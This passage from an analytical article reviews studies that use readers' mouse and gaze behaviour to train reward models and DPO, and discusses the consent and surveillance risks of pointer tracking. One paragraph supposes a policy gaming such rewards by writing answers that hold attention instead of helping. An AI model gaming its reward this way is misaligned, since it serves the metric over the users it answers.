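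The text-only models were also at a disadvantage. Each trained on about 556 pairs, while OpenAI's 2022 reward model learned from rankings for 33,000 prompts and Skywork-Reward-V2 from 26 million pairs. Chang and colleagues did not test a ready-made reward model like these. They also split conversations into separate questions, so the text-only models had to judge answers to questions such as "What is her most important role?" without knowing who "she" was. Claude Sonnet 4.6's low score suggests that the choices were hard to predict from the text, but Claude also lacked the earlier messages. The workers' choices may also have been partly arbitrary, since they knew little about the topics and most answers had no obvious errors.

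Finally, the workers knew that they would have to choose. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, show how strongly a choice can affect where people look. They tracked the eyes of 30 people choosing between pairs of AI-generated images. In the last second before choosing, people's gaze shifted towards the image they were about to pick. In tests on people who were not in the training data, the last image viewed was enough to predict the choice 76% of the time, and the other gaze features predicted it 68% of the time without that information.

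Some of IFLLM's features likewise cover the time when workers were filling in ratings, so part of the signal may come from the act of rating. People using a chatbot at home don't have to choose between answers and aren't paid to read to the end.

### Training eight small models

Kiegeland (2024), in *The Pupil Becomes the Master*, had already proposed using eye tracking as feedback for DPO to control the sentiment of generated text. Chang and colleagues applied the idea to answering questions. They used SFT to train eight language models, each with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on the collected answers. They then trained each model with a version of DPO on the side-by-side pairs, using labels from different sources. Each reward model labelled only pairs that it had not seen in training.

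OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini compared each model's answers before and after DPO on 300 questions, scoring them from 1 to 10. The table shows averages over the eight models.

| Source of the labels | Gain in score | Wins after DPO | Losses after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' own choices | 0.11 | 49.5% | 46.3% |
| ModernBERT, text only | 0.12 | 49.4% | 45.5% |
| Random forest, gaze without mouse | 0.11 | 48.7% | 46.7% |
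| Random forest, mouse and gaze | 0.19 | 50.1% | 45.9% |
| Random forest, mouse without gaze | 0.35 | 53.5% | 42.0% |

Labels based on the mouse without gaze improved scores by 0.35 points out of 10, a small gain but nearly three times that of text-only labels. Longer answers don't explain the difference, because the answers became about 11% shorter on average. The paper's standard errors, about 0.05 points, understate the uncertainty because they reflect the number of test questions but not how well training happened to go for each model. The mouse labels beat the text-only labels for six of the eight models. If each model counts as one observation, their average advantage is 0.23 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.50.

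Adding gaze made the random forest slightly more accurate but roughly halved the training gain. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to noise in the webcam data. Lee, Phatale and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy imperfectly predicts its usefulness in training. But the difference in accuracy here was only ten pairs, which is too small to need an explanation.

### Why predictions beat the real choices

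The workers' own choices trained worse models than predictions that matched those choices only 63% of the time. A difference in training methods may explain this surprising result. For the predicted labels, the team used rDPO, a variant of DPO for unreliable labels. They say it emphasises pairs where the reward model is very confident. The workers' choices came with no measure of confidence, so the team used ordinary DPO, which treats a near-tie like a clear preference.

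Chang and colleagues blame the missing confidence for the weak result. Confidence can't fully explain why the mouse labels succeeded, because the text-only labels also used rDPO and gained only 0.12. The mouse labels may also have helped because reading behaviour filters out arbitrary choices. If a worker reads two answers equally closely and then picks one almost at random, the random forest will be unsure and the pair will count for little in training.

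The workers had also rated the quality of answers on a five-point scale, so a fairer test could have used the gap between the two ratings in a pair as the confidence for rDPO. If the workers' choices then did as well as the mouse labels, the advantage of predicted labels would come from the training method.

### The human check

All the scores above come from GPT-4.1 mini. To check them, the researchers spent $270 on human judgements of one model, Llama 3.2 3B, with two workers judging each of its answers to 30 questions. After training on mouse and gaze labels, the model received a higher overall rating than before in 37% of the judgements and a lower one in 15%. After training on text-only labels, the figures were 25% and 32%. Workers rated the answers from the model trained on mouse and gaze labels as significantly more relevant than those from before training, but their ratings of factual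 accuracy did not differ significantly.

These results support using behaviour, but they don't test the main claim. The version with a gain of 0.35 used mouse data without gaze data, and no person judged its answers. Llama 3.2 3B was also one of the two models that gained more from text-only labels than from mouse labels when GPT-4.1 mini scored the answers (0.54 against 0.26).

The paper is inconsistent about the human results too. One table gives the change in overall quality after text-only training as −0.407, while another gives it as −0.051 and lists −0.407 as the result of a direct comparison. If −0.051 is correct, the contrast between the two kinds of label is much weaker. The judges also agreed poorly, with a correlation of 0.25 to 0.35 between two people's overall ratings.

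### Answers nobody has read

The random forest needs a recording of someone reading the answer, so it cannot score an answer that nobody has read. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that each round of reinforcement learning would require showing the policy's new answers to users. If the policy wrote four answers to every prompt, as Meta's did, people would have to read all four.

A developer could avoid this by using the random forest only to label answers that users have already read, then training a text-only reward model on those labels. But this works best with two answers side by side, and a chat product normally shows one. When the researchers tried to predict a single answer's rating on a scale of one to five, R² was only about 0.05. They attribute this to workers having different standards and rarely varying their ratings within a session. The random forest did better at predicting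 whether a worker preferred the current answer to the previous one (63% of 248 cases). But the two answers were to different questions, so they don't form a preference pair.

A policy trained on reading behaviour could also learn to hold attention instead of helping. Someone who finds what they need in the first sentence may stop there, so an answer that puts the main point last could score higher. Answers became shorter after DPO and showed no sign of this, but the researchers trained on a fixed set of answers and did not let a policy search for text that keeps people reading.

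### GazeReward: predicting gaze from the text

*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) introduces GazeReward, a method that does not need a reader. It uses a model to predict how people would read the prompt and answer, for example how long they would look at each word. A small neural network converts these predictions into the same kind of numerical representation that the reward model uses for words. The reward model receives both representations and learns from preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

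Llama 3 8B improved the most. Its accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.5% on OASST1, a dataset of conversations written and rated by volunteers, and from 53.3% to 62.4% on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. These gains are about as large as IFLLM's, and GazeReward can score an answer as soon as the policy has written it.

But GazeReward contains no information about what any user did. The predicted gaze is calculated entirely from the text, so in principle:

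P(A preferred | text, predicted gaze) = P(A preferred | text)

GazeReward is therefore still a text-only reward model. Predicted gaze can help only by making useful patterns in the text easier to learn, which matters most when training data are scarce. Each GazeReward model was trained on fewer than 7,000 pairs. The models without gaze scored between 41% and 51% on RewardBench, where random guessing scores 50%. The best GazeReward version reached 60.5%, while strong conventional reward models score above 90%.

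The predictions also only roughly imitate real reading. In the laboratory study of 24 people, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared the readers' eye movements with the output of one of GazeReward's two prediction models. The predicted difference in reading time between preferred and rejected answers was weaker than the real one. Among answers on which all the readers agreed, the predicted difference was no longer statistically significant, although the real one still was. The model had learned from small datasets that did not include people choosing between chatbot answers.

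### Consent and surveillance

GazeReward says it raises no privacy concerns because it used only synthetic gaze. IFLLM recorded real people, with their consent and the approval of an ethics board. It stored no video and removed workers' identifiers before releasing the data. But Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without consent.

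A browser asks for permission before a website can use the camera, but not before it tracks the mouse. Mouse movements can reveal more than interest in a text. Leiva and colleagues recorded 1,467 people doing one short shopping search each, with an average of only 25 pointer positions per person. Given one random person from each of two age groups (18 to 35 and 36 to 66), a small neural network could pick out the older one 71% of the time. For gender, the figure was 65%. Leiva and colleagues also cite research that used mouse movements to detect neurodegenerative disorders. A chat company that stored such data to improve its reward model would therefore hold clues to its users' age, gender and possibly health, alongside everything they had typed.

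Users have no easy way to opt out, since websites can track the pointer even in a browser's private mode. Leiva and colleagues built a browser extension that inserts false pointer positions less than a pixel from the real ones, which reduced the neural network's predictions to guesswork. But when they retrained the network on similarly distorted data, it recovered much of its accuracy, reaching 61% for age and 63% for gender. They suggest that browsers limit how long a website can track the pointer, or ask users first.

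People may object when they learn of such recording, as happened at Meta. In April 2026 the company announced that it would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI agents that use computers, rather than to rate chat answers. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 people signed a petition against it. Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or apply for an exemption.

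Stan (2026) reported in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* that Meta paused the whole programme in June because sensitive data had been left exposed. The programme was still suspended in September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), which described an internal leak that exposed the collected data across the company. Meta had promised to use the data for no other purpose, but that promise could not protect employees from a leak.
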